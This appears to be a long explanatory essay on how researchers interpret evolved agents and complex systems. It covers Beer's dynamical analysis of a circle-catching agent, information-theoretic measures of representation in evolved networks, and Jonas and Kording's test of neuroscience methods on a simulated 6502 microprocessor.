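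Beer chose continuous-time recurrent networks because they are perhaps the simplest nonlinear neural networks that run in continuous time. He evolved them so that he wouldn't have to decide beforehand how the network should do the task. If he had designed the agent by hand, he would probably have put in a circle detector, and finding it would have proved nothing.

Beer lists substantial drawbacks. Idealised models are unlikely to give precise predictions testable on real animals. The researcher's choices of task, body and evolutionary algorithm each introduce bias. Many details of the analysis depend on these choices and may have no direct relevance to any real cognitive system. Beer treats the choices as hypotheses to explore and expects some of them to be wrong. He says the model's purpose is to clarify concepts, which makes it a complement to experiments on real animals. In *Minimal model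 explanations of cognition*, Brancazio and Meyer (2023) go further, arguing that Beer's models can be genuine explanations and that simple systems can expose mistaken ideas about which behaviours need internal representations.

The analysis itself also has limits. Beer says it is still quite impossible to visualise or fully characterise the sixteen-dimensional dynamics of even this simple agent. He relied on projections, where two curves can appear to meet even though they are far apart in the dimensions left out, so he checked the merging of the bundles in other projections. The problem was manageable because the agent visits only a tiny part of the possible states during normal behaviour, but someone has to find the right few variables among the sixteen. The separation into a velocity field and a lag is exact only if the network reacts much faster than its input changes. In this agent the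 two happen at similar speeds, so Beer had to examine the transients case by case.

The most serious limit is that Beer analysed only one agent. He and his collaborators had already studied a large set of successful networks for simulated walkers and identified what the networks' solutions had in common. He had not done this for the agents that catch circles, and he says how far his results apply to other agents evolved for the same task remains an open question.

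## The representational view: internal states can carry measurable content

The circle-catching agent may have had representations that Beer could not identify, because he did not measure the information its neurons carried. Supporters of the representational view argue that researchers can define an agent's internal content precisely enough to measure it. They also point to tasks that an agent can perform only if it keeps information that its sensors no longer supply.

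### Would a dynamical analysis find representations?

In *Making Room for Representation*, a commentary on Beer's paper, Bullock (2003) asked what representations would look like to someone using dynamical systems theory. Such an analysis does not assume that an agent manipulates symbols, but this might simply mean that it has no place for representations, just as a description of colliding atoms has no place for beliefs. It would then find none even in a traditional AI program that works by manipulating symbols. Failing to find representations in Beer's agent is therefore evidence that it has none only if the analysis can reveal them where they exist. Bullock wanted supporters of the dynamical view to show that the analysis can do this in practice as well as in principle.

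He also doubted that representations would be easy to recognise. Beer had looked for internal states that correspond fairly simply to the objects and relations in our own description of the task. But an agent's representations might correspond to things that matter for its internal mechanisms and that we would not think to name, and the correspondence might be complicated. For example, a researcher who searched only for states representing "circle" and "diamond" could miss one that tracked how far the object's edge lay from the central rays.

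In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Clark admires Beer's analysis but worries about treating neurons, body and surroundings as interchangeable variables. He gives the example of someone who reads and understands a sign saying not to flush a faulty toilet, then flushes it anyway. Similarly, a child playing Beer's task as a video game may know that a move is a mistake while making it. We can explain such cases by saying that the person represented a goal that failed to control the action. Beer's agent cannot make this kind of mistake, because it uses the same neural resource to judge and to move.

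Clark's point also applies to the object-swapping experiment, which led Beer to argue against describing the agent as making a decision before it acts. Clark replied that people often make a firm decision and later change it, sometimes without any new information, so a reversible commitment can still be a decision. He added that the gap between judgement and action makes misrepresentation distinct from failed behaviour, because an agent can represent the world correctly and still fail when it acts.

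Clark wanted to distinguish influences that change an action by changing what the agent thinks or remembers from those that change it directly. He conceded that he might seem to be moving the goalposts. He did not claim that neurons are special, since someone who counts on their fingers represents a number with part of the body.

Beer replied to the commentaries in *Arches and Stones in Cognitive Architecture*. He later used information theory alongside dynamics, which bears directly on Bullock's question. By 2015 he was naming the relationship between informational and dynamical descriptions as one of the problems researchers must face if they treat brain, body and environment as a single system.

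### Measuring what memory adds

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2013), in *The Evolution of Representation in Simple Cognitive Networks*, proposed a measure called $R$. It is the information that an agent's internal states carry about the environment beyond what the sensors show at that moment. The measure relies on entropy, written $H$, which is the amount of uncertainty about something in bits. A fair coin that nobody has looked at has an entropy of one bit. The definition is

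$$R = I(E;M\mid S) = H(E\mid S) - H(E\mid S,M)$$

- $E$ is the state of the environment.
- $S$ is the state of the sensors.
- $M$ is the state of the rest of the network, including its motor outputs.
- $H(E\mid S)$ is the uncertainty about the environment that remains for someone who can read the sensors.
- $H(E\mid S,M)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who can read the sensors and the internal states.

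Suppose the environment contains a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent's memory holds a copy of it. If the bit is no longer visible, the sensors leave one bit of uncertainty and the memory removes it, so $R = 1 - 0 = 1$ bit. If the sensors still show the bit, there is no uncertainty for the memory to remove, so $R = 0 - 0 = 0$, even though the memory is identical. If the bit is no longer visible and the copy is wrong a tenth of the time, $R$ is about 0.53 bits.

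Marstaller and colleagues exclude information already in the sensors because they do not want to count mere copies as representations. A camera's light-sensitive chip matches the scene in great detail, but they would not say the camera represents it. They also want representations to be capable of error, as a memory is when it goes out of date, and they assume that sensor readings always correlate truthfully with the environment. This fits Clark's demand for a real notion of misrepresentation, but $R$ is an average over many moments, so it cannot be used to identify a particular moment when an agent is mistaken.

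Because of this subtraction, $R$ can be positive even when the memory alone carries no information about $E$. Imagine an agent that smells one of two odours before food arrives. Under one rule, the first odour means edible food and the second means inedible food. Under the other rule, the meanings are swapped. The rule changes unpredictably, and the agent's memory holds the current one. If the two odours are equally common, and so are the two rules, neither the memory nor the odour alone predicts whether the next food is edible, but together they determine it. Here $I(E;M)$ is zero but $R$ is one bit. A probe trained on the memory alone to predict edible food would therefore do no better than chance, even though the memory supplies the information the agent needs to interpret the odour.

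Applying $R$ to a language model requires deciding what counts as its sensors. The model's activations are determined by its weights and the text it is processing. If $S$ is the whole text so far, the activations add no information to it, so $R$ is zero for every property of the world, even one that a probe can decode accurately. If $S$ is only the latest word, the activations can carry information from earlier words, and $R$ can be large. A positive result therefore depends partly on how the researcher separates input from memory. This separation is much easier to make for an evolved agent, because it has physical sensors that hold only the current readings.

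### Evolving agents for a task that needs memory

Marstaller and colleagues adapted Beer's task so that agents could not succeed by reacting only to what they currently saw. The agent can move one square left or right per step along the bottom of a 20-by-20 grid whose left and right edges join. A block two or four squares wide falls for 20 steps, moving one square down and one sideways at each step. The agent should touch small blocks when they land and avoid large ones.

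The agent has four on-off sensors that look straight up, two on each side of a blind gap two squares wide. A large block centred over the gap triggers both inner sensors, the ones next to the gap. A small block partly over the gap triggers just one inner sensor, which a large block never does. These are the only patterns that reveal a block's size. If both left-hand sensors are on, the block could be either size, and if all four are off, either a small block is over the gap or nothing is overhead. A single reading also doesn't show which way the block is moving, so the agent has to compare readings from at least two steps. Marstaller and colleagues report that agents could solve the task only by using memory.

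They evolved two kinds of network, each with four sensor nodes, two motor nodes and ten internal nodes. One was an artificial neural network, whose units add up weighted inputs and pass the total through a smooth S-shaped function. Evolution could change its wiring and its weights. The other was a Markov brain, in which each node is either on or off and small logic gates set the nodes' next states. Each gate reads one to four nodes and writes to one to four nodes, according to a table that evolution could also change.

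The researchers ran evolution 200 times for each kind, with 100 networks per generation and 10,000 generations. Each network faced all 80 combinations of starting position, size and direction. A correct trial multiplied its selection score by 1.1, and an error divided the score by 1.1. Turning one error into a success therefore raised the score by 21%, so selection strongly favored even small improvements. The researchers then traced the best final agent in each run back through its ancestors to the random network at the start.

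To calculate $R$, Marstaller and colleagues described the environment with four yes-or-no properties: whether any sensor was active, whether the block was to the agent's left or right, whether the block was large, and which way it was moving. They recorded the nodes and these properties while the agent performed the task, and counted how often each combination occurred. The sensors determine whether any sensor is active, so by this measure the network can represent at most three bits at any moment. They acknowledge that they chose the properties that they, as experimenters, thought important. Bullock's warning applies here too, since $R$ will not detect a representation of anything that isn't on the list.

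### Representation and fitness

Performance and average $R$ rose over the generations in both kinds of network. The Markov brains did better. In 18 of their 200 runs, the final agent made no errors, while the best artificial neural networks got 77 of the 80 trials right and were still improving when the runs ended. Average $R$ also became significantly higher in the Markov brains, though it stayed below one bit.

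Comparing the final agents from different runs is more informative than comparing two averages that both rise over thousands of generations, since those averages may be largely unrelated. Among the Markov brains, agents with higher $R$ tended to perform better, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Among the artificial neural networks, the correlation was −0.10, not significantly different from zero. Marstaller and colleagues suggest that these networks have difficulty forming memories because they can use only the S-shaped function, whereas logic gates can carry out any logical operation.

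They conclude that $R$ increases with fitness in both kinds of network and should predict an agent's long-term success. The comparison between runs supports this only for the Markov brains. In earlier experiments with neural networks whose layers were fixed, they found that fitness rose while $R$ stayed roughly constant. This matters for extending the result to large models, which are much closer to the artificial neural networks than to the Markov brains.

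The researchers' measurement of $R$ may have missed content in the neural networks. The internal nodes of these networks take values between −1 and 1, and the researchers converted each value to 0 or 1 before calculating $R$. They argue that this does not bias $R$, but their mathematical justification strictly holds only when the steps are very small. Reducing a continuous value to two levels can remove information about the environment but never add any. If a network encoded direction in the difference between 0.2 and 0.8, $R$ would therefore not include that information.

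An agent's movements also affect $R$. If an agent learns to move away from large blocks, its sensors are blank more often, so there is more information that only its memory can supply. Part of the increase over evolution could therefore come from a change in what the agents saw, even if their memories were no better. Researchers could check this by replaying the same sensor sequences to early and late networks and comparing $R$.

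The researchers also measured $H(A_{t+1}\mid S_t)$, the uncertainty about an agent's next motor command $A_{t+1}$ that remains once its current sensor readings $S_t$ are known. This quantity rose over evolution in both kinds of network, and more strongly in the Markov brains. The logic gates in this experiment were deterministic, so the remaining uncertainty must have depended on the network's other nodes. Internal states therefore came to control more of the agents' behaviour. However, the measurement covers all the internal states at once, so it does not show which content was responsible.

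### What the nodes represent

Marstaller and colleagues examined one Markov brain that performed the task perfectly. It used only six of its ten internal nodes. It also read the state of its own motors, so it could use its last movement as information and its motor nodes as extra memory. They could describe the whole network with eight logical rules, one for each of the six internal nodes and one for each motor node, but they still called such designs "epistemically opaque", meaning that we do not understand them at a fundamental level.

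They then calculated $R$ separately for each node and each property. Some nodes mainly represented one property, such as the block's direction, while others represented several. What each node represented changed as the network evolved. Most properties were spread over several nodes, and a pair of nodes could carry more information together than the sum of what each carried alone. Finding the combination of nodes that best represented a property would require searching through the ways of dividing the network into groups, and ten nodes can be divided in 115,975 ways.

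Measuring $R$ with a delay gave some evidence of how representations form within an agent's lifetime. In both kinds of network, the internal states carried more information about the environment one step earlier than about the present, and still more about the environment two steps earlier. The amount fell at a delay of three steps. The researchers attribute this pattern to the time the network needs to compare two sensor readings, work out the block's direction and act. In their view, evolution produces the capacity to represent, and each agent then forms its representations as it watches the block.

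A simpler process could produce part of the same pattern. A chain of nodes that passed each sensor reading along, one node per step, would also hold information about the environment two steps earlier, even if no motor node received input from the end of the chain. The delayed measurement shows that the network retains information about the past, and some of that information is likely useful because the agent needs memory.

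### One agent analysed by information and by dynamics

An experiment by Beer and Paul Williams, published in 2015, also requires memory. The agent encounters two falling objects in sequence and must catch the second only if it is smaller than the first. The agent can no longer see the first object when the second appears, so something must have preserved the first object's size, though not necessarily a neuron. Beer reports that evolution produced both strongly embodied and largely disembodied strategies. An agent could, for instance, store the size in its position by moving further to one side after seeing a larger object. A researcher who looked only at the neurons would then miss the memory.

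In the informational analysis, Beer and Williams calculated how much information each neuron's state carried about the size of the first object at each moment. They could trace how this information rose and fell across the network, and which neurons still carried it after the first object was gone. They then did the same for relative size while the second object was falling. Relative size is useful to trace because it depends on both objects, so a neuron can carry information about it only after the network has combined what it retained about the first object with what it is sensing about the second.

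In the dynamical analysis, they worked out the network's attractors for the sensory input at each moment, much as Beer had done for the circle-catcher. When the second object begins to fall, all of the agent's possible paths head towards a single attractor. As the object gets closer, a bifurcation changes the number of attractors from one to two, and the paths separate into one bundle that leads to catching and another that leads to avoiding.

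The two analyses are connected because the mutual information between a neuron's state and the first object's size depends on how well the paths from different trials stay apart. Suppose the object has four equally likely sizes, and the neuron ends up in a clearly different state after each. Its state then carries two bits about size. If the paths for the two smallest sizes merge, and so do the paths for the two largest, one bit remains. If all four merge, the state carries no information about size. Beer and Williams found this link in their agent, where one neuron carried the most information about relative size when the catching and avoiding paths were most distinct.

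Information depends on what would have happened with objects of other sizes, so we could not obtain the informational account just by describing the path from one trial in less detail. The dynamical account explains why the paths separate when they do, which the amount of information alone does not. Measuring the information in a neuron also doesn't show which route it took to get there, and researchers can easily infer the wrong one.

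The experiment suggests an answer to Bullock. In a dynamical analysis, a representation of an absent object would look like a set of paths that stay apart after the object has gone and later lead to different behaviour. Beer's methods can reveal such a pattern, so his failure to find a representation in the circle-catching agent is more informative than it would be if they could not. However, he did not run this informational analysis on that agent.

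### Information that comes from the surroundings

A network can carry information about its environment without being adapted to it. Suppose an input rises and falls in a regular wave. The current value alone does not show whether the input is rising or falling, because the wave passes through nearly every value in both directions. Now let the input drive a single neuron that has no connections to anything else, not even to itself:

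$$\tau\frac{ds}{dt} = -s + \sin t$$

After the neuron settles into a rhythm, its state follows the same wave with a delay. Its state is still negative when the input rises through zero, and still positive when the input falls through zero. Someone who reads both the input and the neuron's state can tell which way the input is moving, except at the turning points. The neuron adds one bit, so $R$ is 1 for the direction of the wave. This information comes from the regularity of the wave and the neuron's ordinary slowness. It required no evolution, and the neuron does nothing with it.

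Simulations with whole networks show the same problem. In these, 100 evolved networks produced their own oscillations and drove the environment without receiving any input from it. Another 100 networks had random parameters and received the oscillations that the evolved networks had produced. Prediction is usually measured as the mutual information between a network's present activity and the signal a moment later. This was similar for the networks that generated the signal and those that only received it.

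Researchers can tell such cases apart by measuring how much of the information about the next signal was available a moment earlier only in the network, only in the environment, or in both. At the start of each trial, the unique information came from the network in the self-driven networks and from the environment in the passive ones. After a short time, network and signal were in step and contained the same information, so an analysis that averages over a whole trial can miss the early period, which is the only part that reveals the source.

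Similar simulations compared networks trained on a version of Beer and Williams's task with random networks that could not solve it. The trained networks carried about as much information about future input as the random ones. When the experimenters left a gap between the two stimuli, they could distinguish the environment from the network as sources of information. While the first stimulus was present, the environment supplied information about it, and the network soon carried the same information. After the stimulus stopped, the trained network was the only source of that information, which it kept until the second stimulus arrived.

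The results from the gap support the representational view, since the trained network retained something that its surroundings no longer provided. They also show why $R$ needs a baseline from random networks in the same environment. Marstaller and colleagues measured $R$ in 100,000 random networks of each kind, and each of their evolved lines began with a random ancestor. The rise in $R$ therefore exceeds what random networks pick up by chance, although this comparison does not rule out the effect of changed movements.

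### From carrying information to using it

In neuroscience, Pohl, Barack and colleagues (2026) distinguish a neural response that is sensitive to a feature from one that is functional, meaning that the brain uses it downstream. $R$ measures a strict form of sensitivity. The one-neuron memory could keep an $R$ of one bit even if it were not connected to the motors, so a high $R$ is not enough for a representation in the full sense.

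An experiment could test more directly whether a Markov brain uses the nodes that carry the block's direction as a representation of it. Halfway through the block's fall, a researcher could set those nodes to the states that normally accompany the opposite direction. If the agent uses them to represent direction, it should then move as if the block had reversed, while still treating a small block as small. The evidence would be this specific error rather than a general drop in performance, as it was when Beer cut a single connection in the circle-catcher.

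The distinction matters especially when a signal predicts a reward, because observers may assume that the agent values the reward. Beer and two collaborators evolved agents for a task much like the example with two odours. A smell indicated whether the coming food was edible, but the meaning of the smells switched unpredictably, and the agent had to open its mouth only for edible food. The simplest successful agents had three neurons. Beer and his collaborators found that an agent's states after each smell or feeding clustered in a few regions, and they could summarise its behaviour as a small machine that switched between two cycles, one for each meaning of the smells.

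This shows that the agent keeps track of the current rule, but not that it values the food. A candidate for a valuation would be a state that combines the rule with the current smell and so predicts edible food by itself. Finding such a state would not be enough, because edible food in this task always calls for an open mouth, and the state might simply prepare the mouth to open. Researchers could evolve agents for a task in which they sometimes have to open the mouth and sometimes have to move to get the same food. A valuation should stay the same when the required action changes, while a motor signal should change with the action.

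They would also need to alter the signal and watch what the agent does. If they raised it before inedible food, the agent should try to eat. If the agent were choosing between two foods, raising the signal for one should shift its choice towards that food, and a larger increase should shift it further. If they held the signal constant, the agent should lose its preference but still be able to make the movements for either choice.

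A further experiment could separate the value of food from the prediction that it will arrive. Suppose the agent benefits from food only when its energy is low. After it eats, a smell may still predict food as reliably as before, but the food is less useful to it. An internal state that represents the prediction should then stay high, while one that represents the value should fall. The agent would need to have evolved under changing energy levels, because if food had always been equally useful, selection would not have favored telling the two apart.

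Mistakes would provide another test. If the signal is a valuation, it should be high for the wrong food just after the smells switch meaning, and the agent should try to eat that food. The bad result should then lower the signal the next time that smell appears. Occasionally, some other influence might keep the agent's mouth shut while the signal stayed high. The agent would then have judged the food to be good without acting on that judgement, the kind of mismatch that Clark found missing from Beer's circle-catcher.

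## The known-answer view: the microprocessor experiment

Suppose a researcher raises a signal inside an evolved agent, sees the agent choose a different food, and concludes that the signal was a valuation. Without a known answer, nobody can tell whether the conclusion is right. Supporters of the known-answer view therefore want researchers to test each method first on a system they already understand.

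The best-known attempt is Jonas and Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), which studied a chip from early home computers and game consoles as though it were an animal's brain. They applied seven standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the chip and compared the results with what engineers know about how it works.

### Lazebnik's broken radio

Jonas and Kording took the idea from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's essay *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Researchers in his field were publishing about 10,000 papers a year, and he felt that they understood the process less as they gathered more facts. He suspected a flaw in how biologists approach problems. A schoolteacher had once advised him to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, so he imagined biologists trying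 to repair an old transistor radio. The radio had about a hundred components, roughly the number of molecules in a fairly complex cell signalling pathway.

The biologists buy a large supply of identical working radios, open them and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles and look for the damage that stopped the music. One researcher finds a wire that the radio can't play without, and the long extendable object it leads to is named the Most Important Component. A student then finds a graphite object that also seems essential, and shows that some radios play without the long one. The researchers argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two the radio needs. An engineer would presumably recognise the two objects as aerials and the switch as a waveband switch, and would not ask which aerial was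 more important.

Eventually the biologists have a complete catalogue of the parts, their connections and what happens when each part is removed. The catalogue helps them replace a burnt-out component, because they can see the damage, but it doesn't help when several adjustable components are slightly out of tune, since this changes neither their appearance nor their connections. A repairman could fix that fault, and Lazebnik attributed the difference to language. Engineers draw circuits in standard symbols with a quantity for each component, so they can calculate what a circuit does and recognise familiar modules, such as an amplifier, in a device they have never seen.

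Lazebnik expected biologists to object that cells are too complex for this approach. He replied that a method that works badly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complex one. Jonas and Kording rely on the same argument, but they ran the experiment Lazebnik had only imagined. They chose a microprocessor because a radio is much simpler than a nervous system.

### A chip in place of a brain

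The MOS 6502 and its close variant, the 6507, ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari VCS game console. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the casings of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope in 72 tiles, and traced the wiring partly by computer and partly by hand. This produced a complete map of the connections among 3,510 transistors that act as switches. The group inferred from the circuit's layout another 1,018 transistors, which only pull wires up to a high voltage.

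The group used this map to build a simulator that calculates the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, accurately enough to run commercial games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each. The chip only started each game up, and nobody played, because the simulator was too slow and nobody had reconstructed the hardware for the controls.

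In most ways the chip should be easier to study than a brain. It has far fewer parts, its switching transistors are all of one physical type, and it behaves identically every time. The simulation produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second without measurement error, and the experimenter can alter anything. This matters because many neuroscientists believed that a shortage of data was their main obstacle. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes a circular problem in which researchers can't test their algorithms without the data and can't tell whether the data will be useful without tested algorithms. If a method fails on the chip, lack of access can't be the reason.

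### What a satisfying explanation looks like

A processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. An instruction might add the contents of two registers, small stores that hold one byte (eight bits) each. The decoder then sends signals that switch on the arithmetic logic unit, the part that does sums, and the result goes into a register. The next instruction might copy the result to memory. Long sequences of these steps produce everything on the screen.

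Each part of this account opens into a more detailed one. The arithmetic logic unit contains an adder for whole bytes, which consists of one-bit adders in a chain. Each of these takes one bit from each number, $A$ and $B$, and a carry from its neighbour, $C_{in}$. It produces a sum bit $S$ and a new carry:

$$S = A \oplus B \oplus C_{in}, \qquad C_{out} = (A \wedge B) \vee \big(C_{in} \wedge (A \oplus B)\big)$$

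The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or", and $\oplus$ gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, the lowest adder receives two 1s, so it outputs 0 and carries 1. The next adder receives 1, 0 and the carried 1, so it also outputs 0 and carries 1. The third adder outputs the carried 1, which gives 100, or 4.

Logic gates carry out each "and" and "or", and a few transistors make up each gate. The simplest gate is the inverter. A switching transistor connects its output wire to ground when the input is high, and a pull-up transistor keeps the output high the rest of the time, so the output is the opposite of the input.

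Jonas and Kording wanted the methods of neuroscience to lead towards this hierarchy. They mention two tests of understanding. Lazebnik's test is whether we can repair a part, or describe it well enough to replace it with a synthetic one. The other is whether we can give an account at each of Marr's three levels. In *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena in terms of neuron activity*, Coward (2024) stresses that the levels must also connect. No designer can think about trillions of transistors at once. People understand large computers because they can translate a rough description at one level into a more exact one at the next.

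Coward concludes that dynamical systems theory can't provide this understanding, because its models treat components as more or less identical. This criticism is fair for models that average over large populations of neurons, but not for Beer's analysis of the circle-catcher, which gives each neuron its own parameters and links the agent's scanning to particular connections.

### Wiring and lesions

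Jonas and Kording already had the chip's complete wiring diagram, so they tested what they could extract from it with an algorithm they had developed for maps of nerve cells. The algorithm sorts units into types according to what they connect to and over what distance. In the region containing three of the registers, it picked out the transistors that hold the chip's state from one clock tick to the next. Two other types were mostly inverters. Another type controlled whether the registers took data from a shared set of wires or put data onto it.

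These groups are real, but a neuroscientist would probably take them for cell types, while the chip has only one physical type of switching transistor. They reflect a mixture of local and wider circuitry, and they don't show that the registers store numbers or that the processor follows instructions. Jonas and Kording don't dismiss wiring diagrams. Their simulation depended on one, which was enough to predict everything the chip would do, but no available algorithm could turn it into an explanation.

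For the lesions, they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| Exactly one game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors the paper gives for the chip.)

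The 186 transistors in the second row carry out simple functions, such as addition, that have nothing to do with any particular game, so Jonas and Kording call it grossly misleading to label them "*Donkey Kong* transistors" or "*Space Invaders* transistors". In their preprint, *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2016), they wrote that one might conclude such transistors were "uniquely responsible" for a game. The published version has "uniquely necessary", which is closer to what a lesion can show, but even that holds only among the three games they tried.

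The adder shows how a general-purpose part can look specific to one game. If a lesion held the carry from the lowest one-bit adder at 0, the chip would still add 2 and 1 correctly, because that sum needs no carry, but it would get 2 when it added 3 and 1. If *Donkey Kong* needed the second sum to start up and the other games didn't, only *Donkey Kong* would fail. A fourth game might well need the carry too. For the same reason, we can't assume that the 1,565 transistors in the first row do nothing. Some may serve instructions that none of the games used during start-up.

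The lesions were also unusual. Jonas and Kording write of removing transistors, but the simulation forced each lesioned transistor to stay on. In an inverter, this holds the output permanently low, whereas removing the switching transistor would leave it permanently high. The two faults could stop different games. Researchers who disable a unit in a neural network face a similar choice, since setting its activity to zero is only one way to do it.

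### Brightness and correlation

A classic way to study a neuron is to plot how often it fires against some property of the world. Jonas and Kording counted a transistor's change from off to on as a "spike" and plotted each transistor's recent spike rate against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. They used *Space Invaders* because its brightness values were the most evenly spread. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Some responded most to one level, and others had more complicated curves.

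The paper shows five of these transistors, and Jonas and Kording knew that none of them had a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. They suspect that the tuning came from differences between stages of the game. Suppose the program clears its memory while the screen is dark, then draws bright shapes. Any transistor active during the clearing will look tuned to darkness, even though it would behave the same way if the screen were white.

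They then took 64 transistors that spiked at close to the average rate and recorded which of them spiked in each short interval, a pattern that neuroscientists call a spike word. Although most pairs were almost uncorrelated, a model that treated the transistors as independent very poorly predicted how many would spike at once.

The operation $\oplus$ shows how this can happen. If $A$ and $B$ are independent coin flips and $S = A \oplus B$, no two of the three values are correlated, just as neither the odour nor the rule alone predicted edible food in the earlier example. Yet only four of the eight possible combinations occur. Brain recordings also combine weak correlations between pairs with strong overall coordination, and researchers often take this as a clue to how neurons interact. The chip produced a very similar pattern from simple switches, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of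 what kind of interaction produced it.

### Rhythms and influences between regions

Neuroscientists often can't record single cells, so they measure the average activity of a region. Jonas and Kording imitated this by adding up the switching around each of several points on the chip and smoothing the result. The signals looked much like recordings from a brain. Each region had its own rhythms, and power fell with frequency roughly as a power law, $P(f) \propto 1/f^{k}$. Some neuroscientists see such a curve as a sign of self-organised criticality, in which a system keeps itself on the border between order and disorder. That is very hard to believe of a processor. The rhythms may reflect real repetition in the chip's activity. If a program repeats a loop every 20 clock ticks, for instance, the regions the loop uses will be active every 20 ticks. The rhythm is a by-product of the loop, and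 you can't tell from it what the loop computes.

They used the same regional signals to estimate which regions influence which, by a method called Granger causality. It compares two predictions of a signal $Y$, one from its own past and the other from its own past and the past of a second signal $X$:

$$Y_t = \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k Y_{t-k} + \varepsilon_t \qquad\qquad Y_t = \sum_{k=1}^{p} a'_k Y_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{p} b_k X_{t-k} + \varepsilon'_t$$

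If the errors $\varepsilon'_t$ are clearly smaller than the errors $\varepsilon_t$, then $X$ is said to Granger-cause $Y$. Jonas and Kording looked back over $p = 20$ time steps. They used the conditional form of the method, which also accounts for the other recorded regions.

This was their most successful attempt to find out how information flows. The analysis correctly indicated that the decoder influences the status bits, which record facts about recent results, and that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it also produced errors. For *Donkey Kong*, it showed communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for *Pitfall*, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

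Without the known answer, nobody could have separated the correct arrows from the wrong ones. The method measures prediction, and one signal can predict another without affecting it. If an unrecorded part of the chip drives $X$ first and $Y$ a moment later, the past of $X$ will help predict $Y$, though silencing $X$ would leave $Y$ unchanged. Even a completely correct diagram of arrows between regions would not explain how any region does its job.

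### Six components for the whole chip

The last method used every transistor at once. Jonas and Kording arranged the activity during the start-up of *Space Invaders* in a table $X$, with 3,510 rows for the transistors and 100,000 columns for the time steps. They then looked for two smaller tables without negative entries whose product comes close to it:

$$X \approx WH$$

$W$ gives each transistor's share in each of six components, and $H$ gives each component's strength at each moment. Together they approximate 351 million numbers with about 621,000. The method, non-negative matrix factorisation, is one of several that neuroscientists use to reduce large recordings to a few underlying signals.

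Jonas and Kording compared the six components with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One component closely followed the processor's clock, and another followed the clock's opposite phase. A third tracked the signal that switches the chip between reading memory and writing to it. Neuroscientists who find such a match usually conclude that the brain "cares about" the variable.

For these variables the conclusion would be correct, because the chip does use its clock and its read-write signal. This failure therefore differs from the one with pixel brightness, where the match was accidental. But the clock ticks the same way whether the chip is adding, comparing or copying, so a researcher could identify it perfectly and still not know that the chip has an adder. The match also involved some selection. Jonas and Kording chose six components because that number gave the most interpretable results,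 and they showed the particularly interpretable pairings from the 150 possible pairings of components and signals.

### How the methods might be made to work

Kording later went through the methods in slides for a talk, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, and suggested ways to fix some of them.

| Method | Suggested change |
|---|---|
| Lesions | Use specific instructions instead of whole games; switch parts on as well as off; choose the stimulation so that its effects are sparse |
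| Tuning curves | Run many programs and relate activity to instructions |
| Correlations, regional rhythms, Granger causality | "No idea!" |
| Factorisation | Record far more varied states and far more data; allow nonlinear relations |
| Wiring analysis | Infer a hierarchy of structures, with an algorithm faster than the one they used and more specific than clustering |

The change to tuning curves shows why the choice of variable matters. If researchers labelled each clock tick with the instruction the chip was executing, a transistor in the adder should be active during additions in every program, however bright the screen was. Running many programs would also break the accidental link between brightness and the stage of a game. But researchers can't label the ticks this way unless they know that instructions exist. In the slides, Kording notes that neuroscientists face the same problem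 with the brain, whose "instructions" nobody has identified.

Jonas and Kording make a similar point about theory. If they had known only that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one.

### Was the chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording accept that a brain is not a processor, and they advise caution about generalising from one to the other. Neurons are slower and more complicated than transistors, have far more inputs and work in parallel. A small team designed the chip in a few years, while brains evolved. But both systems consist of many simple units in specialised modules, route information flexibly and keep memories. Since most of the differences make the chip easier to analyse, Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the same methods to give more meaningful results on brains.

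A neuroscientist's essay, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, gives such a reason. Engineers keep the levels of a computer independent so that the same program can run on different hardware and the same hardware can run different programs. The microprocessor's transistors were therefore not laid out with *Donkey Kong* in mind. Learning in a brain or a neural network, by contrast, adjusts the connections until the whole system performs better, which could tie internal states more closely to the outside world. As examples, the essay cites neurons that respond to one particular person and features in language models that researchers can turn up or down to steer the output. It presents this explanation as a guess and doesn't claim that such findings thoroughly explain the mechanism.

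This is a strong objection to the lesion and pixel-brightness experiments, which relate transistors to games. The instructions for each game are in a cartridge outside the chip, so no transistor could have been specific to one game. In a trained network, the same weights serve as both the hardware and the program. The objection has less force against the other results. Granger causality compared regions of the chip with one another, and it failed to detect an influence between two of them that was unrelated to the games' content.

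Benster points out in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* that a single faulty transistor often stops the whole chip, while damage to a brain tends to change behaviour subtly. In one experiment, Vladimirov and colleagues used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons in zebrafish larvae. The effects varied widely, and the fish swam more often after losing cells in an area thought to be important for swimming. Lesions may therefore reveal more about brains than about chips. Jonas and Kording answer that they could make cleaner lesions than any biologist, and that brains add a complication because one region can take over from another. They also note that some animals, such as flies and roundworms, depend on single neurons for certain behaviours.

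Part of the brittleness came from how they scored the lesions. They checked only whether the damaged chip drew the first frame, so a chip that failed at the first instruction got the same score as one that failed at the last. Comparing the damaged chip's registers with an intact chip's at each step could have shown where the computation first went wrong.

Jonas and Kording admit that games were a poor choice for isolating a function. Lesions would have been far more informative on a processor that repeated one arithmetic operation. They used games because biologists can't make an animal perform a single computation. People who study neural networks, however, can give a model any input, as often as they like. For them, the poor results with games are a warning about the choice of inputs as well as methods.

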